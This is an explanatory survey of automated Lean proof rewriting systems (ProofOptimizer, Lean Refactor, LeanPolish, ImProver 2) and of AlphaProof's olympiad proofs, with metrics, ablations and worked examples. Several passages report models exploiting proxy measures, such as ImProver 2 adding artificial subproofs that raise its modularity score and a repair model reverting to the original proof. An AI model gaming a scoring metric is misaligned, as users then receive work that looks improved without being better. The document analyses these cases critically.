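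Deleting a tactic that looks redundant caused a bigger slowdown. The theorem is that if two numbers m and n have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, then m + n is at least 72. Both proofs first find that mn = 896, suppose that the sum is below 72, and check cases. The original goes through the values of m up to 71 and tries a quick arithmetic tactic on each. The tactic settles every case except m = 28 and m = 32, so the proof goes through the values of n only for those two. ProofOptimizer dropped the tactic, so its proof checks about 5,000 pairs of values, and the checking time rose from 4.87 seconds to 74.63.

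Such cases are a minority. After shortening, 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs and 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs ran more than 10% faster, mostly because Lean no longer had to execute redundant tactics. Shortening can also remove brute force. One proof tested every whole number from −448 to −1, and ProofOptimizer replaced it with a single call to `omega`, a tactic that solves such arithmetic problems directly. Lean checks the new proof five times as fast.

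Gu and colleagues also repeated the procedure but chose the proof that needed the fewest heartbeats, Lean's measure of computing work, at each round. On miniF2F, every resulting proof was at least as fast as the original. The proofs were somewhat longer, averaging 96 tokens instead of 75. Later systems, including *Lean Refactor* and the one by Milikic and colleagues, optimize for length, checking time and compatibility across Lean versions.

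Length thus indicates fairly well how much redundancy a proof contains, but it becomes a poor guide once the redundancy is gone, because the easiest way to save more tokens is then to replace the argument with an automated tactic. Gu and colleagues say on their project page that the shortened proofs are significantly more readable, but their experiments measured length and checking time and involved no readers.

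### Do shortened proofs make better training data?

Proofs used only to train the next prover don't need human readers. Gu and colleagues retrained one model on Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and another on ProofOptimizer's shortened versions, which averaged 85. With 32 attempts at each miniF2F problem, both models solved around 60%, and the one trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better.

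The benchmark's standard test set has 244 problems, so the gain is about three to five problems, depending on whether the 2% is relative or in percentage points. The group reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the score varies by chance.

Even if the gain is real, brevity may not be the cause. ProofOptimizer was trained from the same base model that the experiment retrained, so its rewrites probably resemble what that model would already write. Gu and colleagues note that the base model had not been trained on proofs as long as the originals and predicted them worse at first, although the two training runs soon reached the same level. Error also jumped occasionally during training on the originals, perhaps because of extremely long proofs. A lower learning rate reduced the jumps without improving accuracy, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Retraining an unrelated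 model on each set separately would help distinguish the effect of shorter proofs from the effect of proofs that resemble the model's own.

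## Rewriting for length, checking time and library version at once

ProofOptimizer pursued one aim at a time, usually length. Library maintainers also want speed and compatibility with later versions, and these aims can conflict. *Lean Refactor*, which Jialin Lu and colleagues posted in May 2026, gives an example from an American school competition. Four natural numbers satisfy

$$abcd = 8!,\quad ab + a + b = 524,\quad bc + b + c = 146,\quad cd + c + d = 104,$$

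and the theorem is that a − d = 10. One proof is a few lines long and has Lean try every value of b up to 525. The other runs to more than 130 lines. It adds 1 to both sides of the last three equations, which turns them into products such as (a + 1)(b + 1) = 525, and works out the four numbers from the factors. Lean checks the long proof more than 20 times as fast.

Proofs also need updating because Lean and Mathlib change almost every week. Their developers rename lemmas and alter how tactics behave, so a proof that compiles today may fail in a few months. Language models are poorly suited to this work because their training data ends before the latest releases and they tend to use names that no longer exist.

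### A bank of rewriting strategies

Lu and colleagues built a database of strategies for the rewriting model to consult, and did not train the model itself. To build the database, they collected theorems from Mathlib and three other sources and had AI models prove those that came without proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then shortened the long proofs and lengthened the short ones, which produced over 200,000 pairs of a long and a short proof of the same theorem. The same model described what had changed in each pair as a reusable strategy and identified the lines it applied to. Filtering and merging duplicates reduced 481,567 descriptions to 9,237 strategies.

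One of them concerns proofs that two matrices are equal. The pattern to look for is a proof that computes each entry separately and then assembles the results. In outline, with the proofs of the facts left out, it looks like this:

```lean
have top_left : (A * B) 0 0 = C 0 0 := by ...
have top_right : (A * B) 0 1 = C 0 1 := by ...
have bottom_left : (A * B) 1 0 = C 1 0 := by ...
have bottom_right : (A * B) 1 1 = C 1 1 := by ...
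have whole : A * B = C := by ...  -- combines the four entries
exact whole
```

The strategy is to delete all five facts and prove the equality directly:

```lean
ext row col
fin_cases row <;> fin_cases col <;>
  simp [Matrix.mul_apply, Matrix.of_apply, Fin.sum_univ_two]
```

Here `ext row col` reduces the matrix equality to equality of the entries at each row and column. The two `fin_cases` tactics list the four possible positions, and `simp` computes each entry from the definition of matrix multiplication. The bank entry includes a warning that this works only if one tactic can finish all four cases.

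The paper's other sample strategy contains a mistake. Given an x that satisfies P(x, y) for every y, the goal is to find one that satisfies P(x, y − k) for every y. The same x already works, since y − k is another value of y. The strategy is to use x + k, which does not work in general. This mistake got past an LLM judge that screened the strategies for correctness, so the bank probably contains other errors. These can waste attempts, but Lean still checks every rewrite.

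Each strategy also has a median change in checking time, taken over the pairs that illustrate it, and a list of Lean versions on which all of its shortened proofs compile. If the user wants the shortest proof, the system picks the strategies that best match the code. For a proof that checks faster, it takes a larger set of matches and puts those with the best median change in checking time first. For a particular Lean version, it removes the strategies not known to work on that version.

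The model then works in three roles. As planner, it reads the proof and the retrieved strategies and lists possible changes. As rewriter, it makes one of these changes. If Lean rejects the result, the model has up to three attempts as debugger to repair it. The debugger's instructions forbid returning to the original proof, which the repair model roughly did when Gu and colleagues tried repair with ProofOptimizer. After each success, the planner starts again from the shorter proof, with a limit of 30 model calls.

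### How much shorter the proofs became

The main tests used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Lu and colleagues also removed the planner, the bank or both, and tried giving the planner random strategies. The table shows the average percentage cut in tokens per proof.

| Proofs | No planner or bank | Bank only | Planner only | Planner, random strategies | Planner and bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
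| miniF2F | 79.4 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 88.4 |
| PutnamBench | 37.0 | 41.2 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 70.4 |
| Putnam 2025 | 63.9 | 68.2 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 79.3 |
| Analysis | 12.1 | 17.2 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 33.5 |
| FLT | 11.4 | 12.4 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| PFR | 7.9 | 8.7 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| PhysLean | 10.9 | 10.8 | 18.7 | 23.2 | 27.7 |

The first three rows are competition problems. The Putnam 2025 proofs come from Seed-Prover 1.5, a later version of ByteDance's prover. The other four rows are research-level projects: a companion to Terence Tao's analysis textbook, work towards a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a formal proof of a conjecture in combinatorics, and a physics library. Their proofs shrank much less and depend on 35 to 41 other results on average, compared with about 3 for miniF2F.

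ProofOptimizer had cut the same miniF2F and PutnamBench proofs by 87.9% and 57.2%. Lean Refactor beats ProofOptimizer on PutnamBench even without its bank, so much of its lead comes from using a capable general model that works in planned steps. This also weakens the case for training a specialized model. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a plain prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut PutnamBench proofs by only 18% with 32 attempts. The simplest version of Lean Refactor cut them by 37% with 30 calls, though a newer model and the chance to repair errors could both have contributed.

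The bank helps, but usually less than the planner. On PutnamBench, the planner alone adds 25 points and the bank adds another 8. Random strategies are usually about as good as none, so the choice of strategy seems to matter more than having extra text in the prompt. On PhysLean, though, random strategies gave half the benefit of well-chosen ones. The bank's gain on PFR is under two points on 45 theorems and could be chance.

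Lean Refactor shortened proofs more than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, when both used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and had the same spending limit. Claude Code shortened the PutnamBench proofs by 33.7% and the Analysis proofs by 7.9%, and access to the bank raised these figures only to 34.9% and 10.1%. Lean Refactor reached 48.8% and 18.3% without the bank, and 51.4% and 21.1% with it.

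### Asking for speed

When Lean Refactor chose strategies by similarity alone, the time to check a miniF2F proof rose by about 100% on average, even though it fell by an average of 1.5 seconds. The two averages differ because a proof that slows from 1 second to 20 counts as a 1,900% increase, while one that speeds up from 20 seconds to 1 counts as a 95% cut. A few proofs that slow down sharply, like the one that tries every b up to 525, can therefore dominate the average percentage.

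Putting fast strategies first turned this into an average cut of 30%. The average cut without strategies was 27%, so on miniF2F the speed measurements mostly offset harm caused by the bank. They were more useful on harder problems, where the average cut in checking time rose from 36% without strategies to 43% on PutnamBench, and from 50% to 60% on Putnam 2025. On the research proofs, the average cut in heartbeats was between 3% and 11%.

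These gains might have been larger if the system had measured speed while rewriting. In the published algorithm, Lean Refactor keeps a rewrite if it compiles and is shorter, whatever the user's goal. The goal affects only which strategies the model is given, so the system accepts a slower proof that is even one token shorter and rejects any faster proof that is longer.

### Whether rewritten proofs survive updates

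Lu and colleagues tested compatibility in two ways, first by having the system rewrite PutnamBench proofs on three older Lean versions. Strategies filtered for the right version gave the best result in four of six comparisons, by one to three points. The filter failed on the oldest version, where it left few strategies. It is strict because a strategy qualifies only if all its shortened proofs compile. Each strategy in the bank merges about 50 descriptions on average, so a single unrelated failure can exclude a useful strategy.

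In the other test, which matters more to a maintainer, Lu and colleagues compiled proofs written for Lean 4.19 unchanged on later releases. The table gives the number that still compiled, out of 194 for miniF2F and 75 for PutnamBench.

| Release | miniF2F, original | miniF2F, ProofOptimizer | miniF2F, Lean Refactor | PutnamBench, original | PutnamBench, ProofOptimizer | PutnamBench, Lean Refactor |
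|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 187 | 188 | 189 | 64 | 63 | 64 |
| 4.23 | 151 | 170 | 175 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| 4.29 | 140 | 161 | 166 | 52 | 42 | 43 |

After version updates, shortened proofs broke less often than the originals on miniF2F but more often on PutnamBench, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect of shortening depends on the collection. Nearly all of the difference on both collections arose with version 4.23. Original and shortened proofs broke at similar rates before and after that version. Both results may therefore be due to a few changes in one release, which would make them a weak basis for predicting how short proofs will fare in the next one.

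### Lean Refactor Arena

Lean Refactor Arena combined the three aims into a single score. According to its *Contributing* page, the organisers asked for proofs that were long and slow to check, and whose statements were identical, character for character, in several versions of a project. The final benchmark has 60 problems, ten from PutnamBench and ten from each of five Lean libraries. Each problem lists the versions on which a proof must work, for a total of 127 checks.

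Suppose the original proof has t₀ tokens and needs h₀ heartbeats, and the rewrite has t tokens, needs h heartbeats and compiles on k of the m listed versions. The score is

$$S = \frac{L + H + C}{3},\qquad L = 100\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_0}\right),\quad H = 100\left(1 - \frac{h}{h_0}\right),\quad C = 100\,\frac{k}{m}.$$

The original proof scores 33.3 because it compiles on every listed version but saves no length or time. If a problem lists two versions, a proof that fails on one loses 16.7 points, so serious entrants treat compatibility as a requirement and compete on length and speed.

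Cheng (2026), in *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices*, works through a theorem from Strata, one of the five libraries. The theorem states that inserting extra variables into a context, and renumbering an expression's variables to match, leaves the expression's type unchanged. The original proof goes through the kinds of expression one by one, using 209 tokens and 17,562 heartbeats. Cheng entered both of the competition's tracks, and both rewrites instead follow the recursion of the type-checking function, which already divides the problem into suitable cases. One has 23 tokens and needs 2,973 heartbeats, and the other has 25 tokens and needs 1,657. The longer one scores higher, 92.9 to 90.7, because in this problem one token counts as much as 17,562/209, or about 84, heartbeats. Across the benchmark this rate ranges from 1.4 to 16,013 heartbeats per token,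 so no fixed rule about when to prefer a slower tactic can work for every problem.

Milikic and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, won the track for open models. They ran a Qwen model on four graphics processors for up to eight hours per problem. The model could read the library's source, look at goals, measure which tactics were slow and submit complete proofs for checking. A separate host program decided whether to keep each proof. It ignored gains in S of 0.02 or less and checked that the statement had not changed.

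They gave the model the same five general suggestions for every problem, such as proving a repeated argument once or following a function's own recursion. This was far less guidance than Lean Refactor's bank contains. The model's proofs scored 82.07 on average. A program without a language model then ran sixteen clean-up passes, which made changes such as deleting unused facts and replacing broad tactics with narrower ones. The passes improved 28 of the 60 proofs but raised the average only to 82.18. The final proofs passed all 127 checks, so C was 100 and the average of L and H was about 73%.

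Stronger models did better in the other track, which allowed commercial models at up to 3 dollars per problem. Cheng scored 86.31 there, placing eighth at the deadline, while the leader scored 92.57. Cheng's entry in the open track scored 82.55 on the public board, slightly above the 82.18 that Milikic and colleagues measured on their own machines. These scores come from different measurements, so they can't be used to rank the two entries.

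Cheng's results suggest that written advice has limited value for this task. In trial runs, the models tried only 172 of the 8,359 library lemmas that their prompts suggested. Cheng therefore turned many of the lessons from the development runs into rewriting rules that a program applies and Lean checks. Rules fixed before the final problems appeared added 0.93 points, considerably more than EPFL's clean-up. In another comparison, two passes of similar rules added 0.97 points to proofs from Cheng's open model and 0.30 to those from the commercial ones. Cheng developed these later rules on the competition problems themselves, so they might add less elsewhere. Still, the comparison fits the idea that mechanical clean-up helps most with proofs from weaker models, which leave more to clean up.

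### How far fixed rules can go

In *LEANPOLISH*, Bourigault (2026) measured how much such rules can do without a language model. Where a tactic closes a goal, LeanPolish tries up to fifteen standard tactics in a fixed order and replaces the original with the first shorter one that works. It also removes unused facts and tactics that never run, and merges nearly identical facts. In one example, it reduced a simplification with seven named rules and the three tactics after it to the single tactic `ring`.

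One pass removed 19.7% of the tokens in Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs. Repeating it until nothing changed removed 27.5%, since one edit often makes another possible. On 19 PutnamBench proofs, one pass removed 6.1% and repeated passes removed 16.1%. A single pass on a less busy computer removed 11.9%, because fewer searches timed out. One pass shortened AxiomProver's proofs by 1.3% and a sample of Mathlib by 0.27%.

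Seed-Prover 1.5's solutions to Putnam problems B1 and B2 allow a rough comparison between LeanPolish and Lean Refactor, which uses a language model. LeanPolish found nothing to cut in B1 and removed 6.2% of B2, while Lean Refactor shortened the theorems from the same two solutions by 79% on average. That average gives short theorems as much weight as long ones, but the gap is too large for this alone to explain it. Most of the excess in these proofs is probably steps that contribute to the argument rather than dead code, and removing them requires a different argument or a stronger tactic.

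LeanPolish was also meant to produce training data, and its 33,402 accepted edits came with 65,596 failed attempts. Bourigault trained a model to pick the successful tactic from each group of attempts, and it was right every time. But the search had stopped at its first success, so the successful tactic was always last, and a rule that ignored the goal and picked the last tactic was also right every time. When Bourigault recorded the result of all fifteen tactics, the trained model found the best one 70% of the time and the rule never did. Trying the tactics in order and checking them with Lean found it 77% of the time.

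Training on pairs of whole proofs, from before and after LeanPolish's edits, was more useful. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model shortened the 19 PutnamBench proofs by 5.5%, up from 2.8% but still well below the 16.1% from the rules alone. When the model proposed small edits after a LeanPolish pass, an untrained version given four examples did about as well as a trained one. Without these controls, gains from repeated search and checking could easily have been credited to training.

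### Names, lemma boundaries and readability

Renaming leaves a token count unchanged, but removing a name can lower it. The Arena's tokenizer counts `t.2.1`, which means the first part of the second part of `t`, as one token. For the theorem `flip_and`, the proof `exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩` has 6 tokens. Splitting the assumption into two named facts with `rcases h with ⟨hp, hq⟩` and then writing `exact ⟨hq, hp⟩` takes 14. The shorter proof is clear here, but in a long proof a reader has to remember what `t.2.1` refers to. One of Cheng's rules replaces named facts with expressions like `t.2.1`, and it improved 12 of the 60 problems. Another lets proofs use the names that Lean generates automatically.

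Lean Refactor offers some indirect evidence about readability. Between 42% and 67% of its rewritten proofs, depending on the collection, used fewer outside results than the originals, and fewer than a quarter used more. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of real simplification and better readability, though they did not ask any readers. But a proof can also stop naming lemmas because an automated tactic now finds them, and then the reader sees less of the argument.

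LeanPolish has a filter that forbids using general automation to replace a step in which the author spelled out a term or named a lemma, even when Lean would accept the change. The model trained on LeanPolish's edits did not learn this rule, and broke it in 526 of the 753 edits it made to AxiomProver's proofs with the fifteen standard tactics. One of these edits saved 27 tokens by using `tauto`, a tactic for propositional logic, to replace code that showed explicitly how to swap the two halves of an "and" in both directions. Enforcing the filter lowered the combined system's length reduction on these proofs from 3.65% to 2.38%. Bourigault notes that the study measured neither readability nor maintenance effort, so how much the filter helps people remains unknown.

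The Arena's rules also fix how the file is divided into lemmas. An entry may state a repeated argument once inside a proof, but it may not add a new declaration to the file. When two theorems share an argument, a maintainer would normally move it into a helper lemma that both could use, but an Arena entry that did this would score zero.

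## ImProver 2 and the rewriting of AlphaProof's olympiad proofs

The machine-found proofs in the previous sections are long and repetitive, but each line is fairly ordinary Lean. AlphaProof's proofs from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, by contrast, contain syntax that even experienced Lean users found hard to read. In May 2026, Ahuja and colleagues presented ImProver 2, a small trained successor to ImProver, and tried it on two of these AlphaProof proofs.

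### What makes AlphaProof's proofs hard to follow

Problem 6, the hardest in the contest, concerns functions from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, states it, such a function f is "aquaesulian" if, for all x and y,

$$f(x+f(y)) = f(x)+y \quad\text{or}\quad f(f(x)+y) = x+f(y).$$

The task is to find the smallest integer c such that, for every aquaesulian f, the expression f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. AlphaProof's proof begins like this:

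```lean
exists@?_
useλu b=>if j:u 0=0then by_contra λc=>?_ else ?_
```

The first line splits the theorem into two goals, that 2 is enough and that no smaller number is. The second line starts on the first goal. It takes an arbitrary function `u`, with the assumption `b` that `u` is aquaesulian, and separates the case u(0) = 0 from the case u(0) ≠ 0. In the first case it also supposes that the claim is false, in order to reach a contradiction. Most Lean users would write something closer to this:

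```lean
constructor
· intro f hf
  by_cases h0 : f 0 = 0
  · by_contra h
```

The names cause as much trouble as the syntax. Lean users usually start an assumption's name with `h`, like the `h` in `flip_and`. In AlphaProof's proof, `hz` is a rational number, and the main assumption is named `b`. Most intermediate facts have no name, so Lean gives them the default name `this`, and each new `this` hides the one before.

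The core of the proof is a long series of lines such as `have:=b (-a)$ hz+u a`, which applies the aquaesulian property with x = −a and y = hz + u(a). Between these lines, the proof calls `simp_all`, a tactic that simplifies the goal and all the assumptions together. Each application of the property gives an "or" statement, and `simp_all` eliminates alternatives without showing which ones or why. A reader can check that Lean accepts the proof but learns little about aquaesulian functions from it.

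Wieser (2024) announced the proofs on the Lean forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Floris van Doorn found them "incredibly ugly" there but was amazed that the system had solved the problems at all. He pointed to the expression `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))`, which just means u(−a), and to the start of the proof of problem 2, an induction on the number 12, which AlphaProof wrote as `(10)+2`. An induction proves a claim for zero and then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Here the claim doesn't depend on the number, so the zero case contains the full argument and the second case only has to repeat its own assumption. AlphaProof proved the second case with the odd command `congr 26`. Lean experts later added the helpful comments that appear in the published proofs.

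The forum users explained the useless steps in several ways. Kevin Lacker compared them to the pointless moves that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made in games it was already winning, because a one-point win counted as much as a twenty-point win. Joseph Myers suggested the useless steps might give the system extra computation before a hard step, as filler words sometimes do for language models. Kim Morrison thought AlphaProof had learned mostly by playing against Lean and little from reading human proofs, and worried about whether future AI systems and mathematicians would understand each other.

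Morrison's explanation fits what Hubert and colleagues later published about the training. AlphaProof first learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. It then learned from its own attempts at about 80 million problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For each olympiad problem it solved, it also trained for two to three days on variants of that problem. Human proof steps made up a tenth of the data in the main phase, which evidently wasn't enough to keep the style conventional. The paper's supplement contains six more proofs, most of them just as dense. One, about an integral, has a separate case for there being no real numbers.

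AI systems can write olympiad proofs that are easier to read than AlphaProof's. In 2025 Google DeepMind entered a system that wrote in ordinary language, and it quoted the olympiad's president as saying that graders found most of the system's solutions easy to follow (Google DeepMind, 2025). But those proofs were not in Lean, so people had to check them.

Jason Rute predicted in Wieser's thread that language models could already clean up AlphaProof's code, because refactoring a correct proof should be much easier than finding one. Jason Gross objected that improving a proof can be as hard as finding it. If someone proved Fermat's Last Theorem for all numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ by checking every case, shortening that proof to the length of the real one would be about as hard as proving the theorem. Rute replied that he meant making the same argument more readable, not finding a different one. The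 two olympiad proofs that ImProver 2 rewrote illustrate the difference, since the proof of problem 2 has a good argument written in odd syntax, while the proof of problem 6 is mostly a long series of substitutions.

### Training on better and worse rewrites

Unlike the first ImProver, ImProver 2 trains a model. It starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that a formalization project can run on its own machines. The group used a single computer with eight GPUs.

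In each round, the current model rewrites each training theorem's proof several times. Lean checks the rewrites, and a program scores the correct ones on the chosen measure. A rewrite is a "winner" if it compiles and improves the score by more than a set threshold. All others are "losers", even correct ones that improve the proof too little. The program then pairs winners with losers, and better winners with worse ones. ProofOptimizer's expert iteration trained only on good rewrites, whereas these pairs also give the model examples to avoid, and the pairs of winners teach it to prefer large improvements to small ones.

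For each pair, training reduces the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

The first term falls when the model raises the probability of the better rewrite relative to the worse one, which can happen even if both become less likely. The second term, weighted by α, falls only when the better rewrite itself becomes more likely.

A model trained repeatedly on its own latest output can start to produce less varied output, so Ahuja and colleagues mixed in rewrites from earlier rounds. They also left out theorems that the model already improved in a large share of its attempts. They trained a separate version for each measure and stopped when results on held-out theorems got worse, which happened after two or three rounds.

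The model receives three kinds of context along with the proof. The first is the list of goals after each tactic, as in ImProver's Chain-of-States prompts, and the second is the statement of every definition and theorem named in the original proof or its statement. The third is a plain-language version of the theorem and its proof, which the untrained base model writes by explaining each tactic in turn. These explanations may contain mistakes, but they only guide the rewriting, and Lean still checks the result. When the base model was tested on shortening proofs, most of the benefit came from the goals, and the plain-language versions helped only slightly.

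### Counting tactics, named lemmas and subproofs

ImProver 2 measures length by the number of tactics, as the first ImProver did. The other two measures are new, and the group chose them with advice from mathematicians who use Lean.

The dependency measure, an idea from Heather Macbeth, counts the different outside lemmas that a proof names, and lower is better. One of the paper's examples is a Mathlib theorem about coatoms, which are the elements directly below the top of an ordering. The original proof is a single rewriting tactic that names five lemmas, three of which only rearrange "and", "if" and "there exists". ImProver 2's version proves the two directions of the equivalence separately. It simplifies both with the definition of a coatom and two lemmas about the ordering, then uses `tauto` for the logical rearranging. The count falls from five to two, so a beginner has less to look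 up, though the proof grows from one tactic to four. The paper acknowledges that a lower count may only mean that an automated tactic now finds the lemmas. The same is true of Lean Refactor's counts of outside results.

The modularity measure counts independent subproofs. To compute it, a program turns the proof into a tree of tactics. If a tactic transforms the current goal, whatever remains to be proved is an ordinary branch. If a tactic such as `have` introduces a separate claim, the proof of that claim is a "spawned" branch. A spawned branch adds one to the score if it passes three tests:

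- Its claim must not repeat an earlier goal or restate the goal it is meant to help prove. Changes of variable names or the order of parameters make no difference.
- Its proof must take more than two steps, which excludes claims that one automated tactic can settle.
- The main proof must use the claim, or another subproof that itself counts must use it. Two claims that support only each other score nothing.

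The paper's example tree comes from a library on modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The theorem is that a system called KD5 is no stronger than another called KD45, so anything provable in the first is provable in the second. In outline, with shorter names, the proof is:

```lean
theorem KD5_weaker : KD5 ≤ₛ KD45 := by
  have h₁ : KD5.axioms ⊆ KD45.axioms → KD5 ≤ₛ KD45 := by
    intro h
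    apply normal_weakerThan_of_subset
    assumption
  have h₂ : KD5.axioms ⊆ KD45.axioms := by
    intro φ hφ
    cases' hφ with hφ hφ
    · simp_all
    · simp_all
  exact h₁ h₂
```

The tree has two spawned branches. The branch for `h₁` has three steps, `intro`, `apply` and `assumption`. The branch for `h₂` has four, because `cases'` splits the axioms into two kinds and `simp_all` deals with each. The last line of the main proof uses both claims, and neither is an exact copy of an earlier goal, so the modularity is 2.

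This is correct by the measure's definition, but `h₁` contributes little. It is the claim that the theorem follows if one set of axioms contains the other, which is just the library lemma `normal_weakerThan_of_subset` applied to these two systems. It could also be proved in two steps, `intro h` and then `exact normal_weakerThan_of_subset h`. By the paper's definition `h₁` would then be too short to count, and the score would fall to 1 even though the proof had become tidier.

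Still, the measure is much harder to exploit than the first ImProver's share of `have` statements, which favoured the clumsy proof of `flip_and`. That proof has a modularity of 0, because `h1`, `h2` and `h3` are trivial to prove and `h_main` repeats the theorem.

### Results on research proofs

The main test used miniCTX-v2, a collection of theorems from human-written, research-level Lean projects. The group trained on other theorems from such projects and excluded every source file that contained a test theorem. The table gives the average improvement per theorem when each model had 16 attempts. "Context" means the goals, statements and plain-language versions that ImProver 2 also receives.

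| Model | Tactics removed | Named lemmas removed | Subproofs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Base model with context | 0.236 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| ImProver 2 | 0.330 | 0.206 | 0.143 |
| First ImProver | 0.355 | 0.047 | 0.088 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion parameters | 0.308 | 0.153 | 0.055 |
| The same with context | 0.355 | 0.209 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5-high | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
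| GPT-5-high with context | 0.875 | 0.315 | 0.183 |

ImProver 2 added about one subproof for every seven theorems, more than GPT-5-high, OpenAI's 2025 model with a high reasoning setting, when GPT-5-high sees only the proof. Given the same context as ImProver 2, GPT-5-high is ahead on all three measures, and a version of GPT-5 with less reasoning also beats ImProver 2 on modularity, at 0.153. Ahuja and colleagues therefore describe their result as evidence that specialized training works, and do not claim that their model is the best available. A 7-billion-parameter model that approaches the performance of these systems would still be useful to a project processing a whole library cheaply.

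Context alone barely changed the base model's modularity score, so nearly all of that gain came from training. The score was 0.062 after one round, 0.134 after two and 0.143 after three, then fell to 0.096. For shortening, context and training each contributed about half of the gain. This difference makes sense if the main difficulty with modularity is knowing what the metric rewards. The prompt describes in a paragraph what counts as a subproof, but a model trained on scored examples can learn the scoring program's actual criteria, including any weaknesses in them.

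ImProver 2 raised the score of only 11.8% of the test theorems after the third round, which the group chose for modularity. The paper's comparison with other models lists 6.5%, but this matches the fourth round, after the model had got worse. The averages therefore combine a small number of successful rewrites, most of which probably gained one or two subproofs, with a large majority of proofs that did not improve.

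After training, more of the model's edits also failed. Before training, 75.4% of its results in the dependency test compiled, but only 3.7% of theorems got an improved proof. After two rounds, 46.4% compiled and 10.6% of theorems improved. On modularity, the share that compiled was highest after the first round, at 67.9%, and fell to 57.9% by the third, while the share of improved theorems rose from 4.4% to 11.8%. A model that avoids risky edits can produce many rewrites that compile but improve nothing. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model tested, compiled on 89.4% of theorems in the dependency test but improved only 6.5%. Since a failed rewrite leaves the old proof in place, a model that tries riskier edits is usually the better choice. The group suggests that an agent able to repair its failures might keep more of these edits.

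The results also varied between projects. ImProver 2 removed an average of 1.28 tactics per theorem in HepLean, a physics library, compared with 0.016 in Mathlib. One HepLean lemma involves three lists of operators. Each list can be bosonic or fermionic, and the lemma's author simplified the eight combinations separately. ImProver 2 used one large simplification for all of them, which cut the proof from 43 tactics to 24. A few proofs like this can raise the overall average considerably.

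Mathlib's proofs improved more than average on the other two measures, with 0.306 named lemmas removed and 0.163 subproofs added. The first ImProver also shortened Mathlib proofs least, probably largely because they are difficult. ImProver 2 could clearly rewrite them in other ways, so it more likely shortened them least because they were already concise.

### Whether more subproofs make a better proof

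Two of the paper's other examples raise doubts about the value of the modularity gains. One is another theorem about modal logics, that KD is no stronger than KDB. The human proof has a modularity of 0 and is one line, which applies `normal_weakerThan_of_subset` and has Lean check the inclusion of axioms automatically. ImProver 2 turned it into a proof with the same `h₁` and `h₂` as the example tree, which raised the score to 2. The new version states the inclusion explicitly, which could help a student, but a library maintainer would probably prefer the single line.

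The theorem in the other example concerns a polynomial p and states that a certain quantity is zero. The human proof has one case for p = 0 and one for p ≠ 0. ImProver 2 moved the two arguments into separate claims, one for each case, then split into the same two cases to combine them. Ahuja and colleagues say that this makes the case structure explicit, but the original split was already explicit. The useful addition is the comments, which explain each step in words, but the measure ignores them.

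In all three examples, at least one of the new claims is the theorem with an extra assumption. The filter catches exact restatements but evidently misses this pattern, and the model may have learned to produce it. The prompt includes an instruction not to create artificial subproofs to raise a score, but that can't have much effect if training rewards them. The group acknowledges that its safeguards still allow some debatable decompositions and calls all three measures proxies that no reviewers have validated.

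### Rewriting AlphaProof's proofs

The AlphaProof test is a case study in the paper's appendix, separate from the main evaluation. ImProver 2 had trained only on proofs written by people. The group first updated AlphaProof's proofs by hand from Lean 4.10 to 4.17, then gave the model 64 attempts at each task, four times the usual number. They report three rewrites:

| Problem | Aim | Before | After |
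|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fewer tactics | 80 | 54 |
| 6 | Fewer named lemmas | 18 | 15 |
| 6 | More subproofs | 0 | 3 |

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same number g for every n from some N onwards. The only such pair is (1, 1). The argument in AlphaProof's proof is short once one thinks of dividing by ab + 1. This number has no common factor with a or b, so by a theorem of Euler there is an exponent φ for which

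$$a^{\varphi} \equiv b^{\varphi} \equiv 1 \pmod{ab+1},$$

where ≡ means that two numbers leave the same remainder. Take n = φ(N + 1) − 1. Then aⁿ·a ≡ 1, and since ab ≡ −1, it follows that aⁿ ≡ −b. So ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. By the same reasoning it divides bⁿ + a, and hence it divides g. Now take n = φN. This time aⁿ + b ≡ 1 + b, and g divides aⁿ + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1. That is possible only if a = 1, and by symmetry b = 1.

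AlphaProof's original proof takes a long detour before it reaches this argument. It supposes that (a, b) is not (1, 1), so its goal is to find a contradiction. It then claims that a + b divides g and spends many lines deriving a contradiction from that claim, which it still has to prove. It reduces the claim to a different statement about divisibility, but instead of proving that statement it applies the tactic `exfalso`, which changes the goal back to finding a contradiction. The argument about ab + 1 begins only then, and it uses nothing from the detour.

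Hubert and colleagues describe a reward that counts only the tactics on the longest branch, which helps explain why such a detour could survive training. The claim about a + b creates two branches, one that uses it and one that proves it, and the long argument about ab + 1 is in the second. If that is the longest branch, as it seems to be, the work in the first branch did not lower the reward. The detour lengthened the longest branch by only about three tactics.

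ImProver 2 removed the whole detour, so its version goes straight from the opening step to the claim that ab + 1 divides g. It also removed the induction on 12 and `congr 26`. The check that (1, 1) works is a little clearer too. AlphaProof had proved 0 < 1 with `by left`, a tactic for choosing the first of two alternatives, which works here only because of how Lean defines inequality between natural numbers. The rewrite cites `Nat.zero_lt_one` instead.

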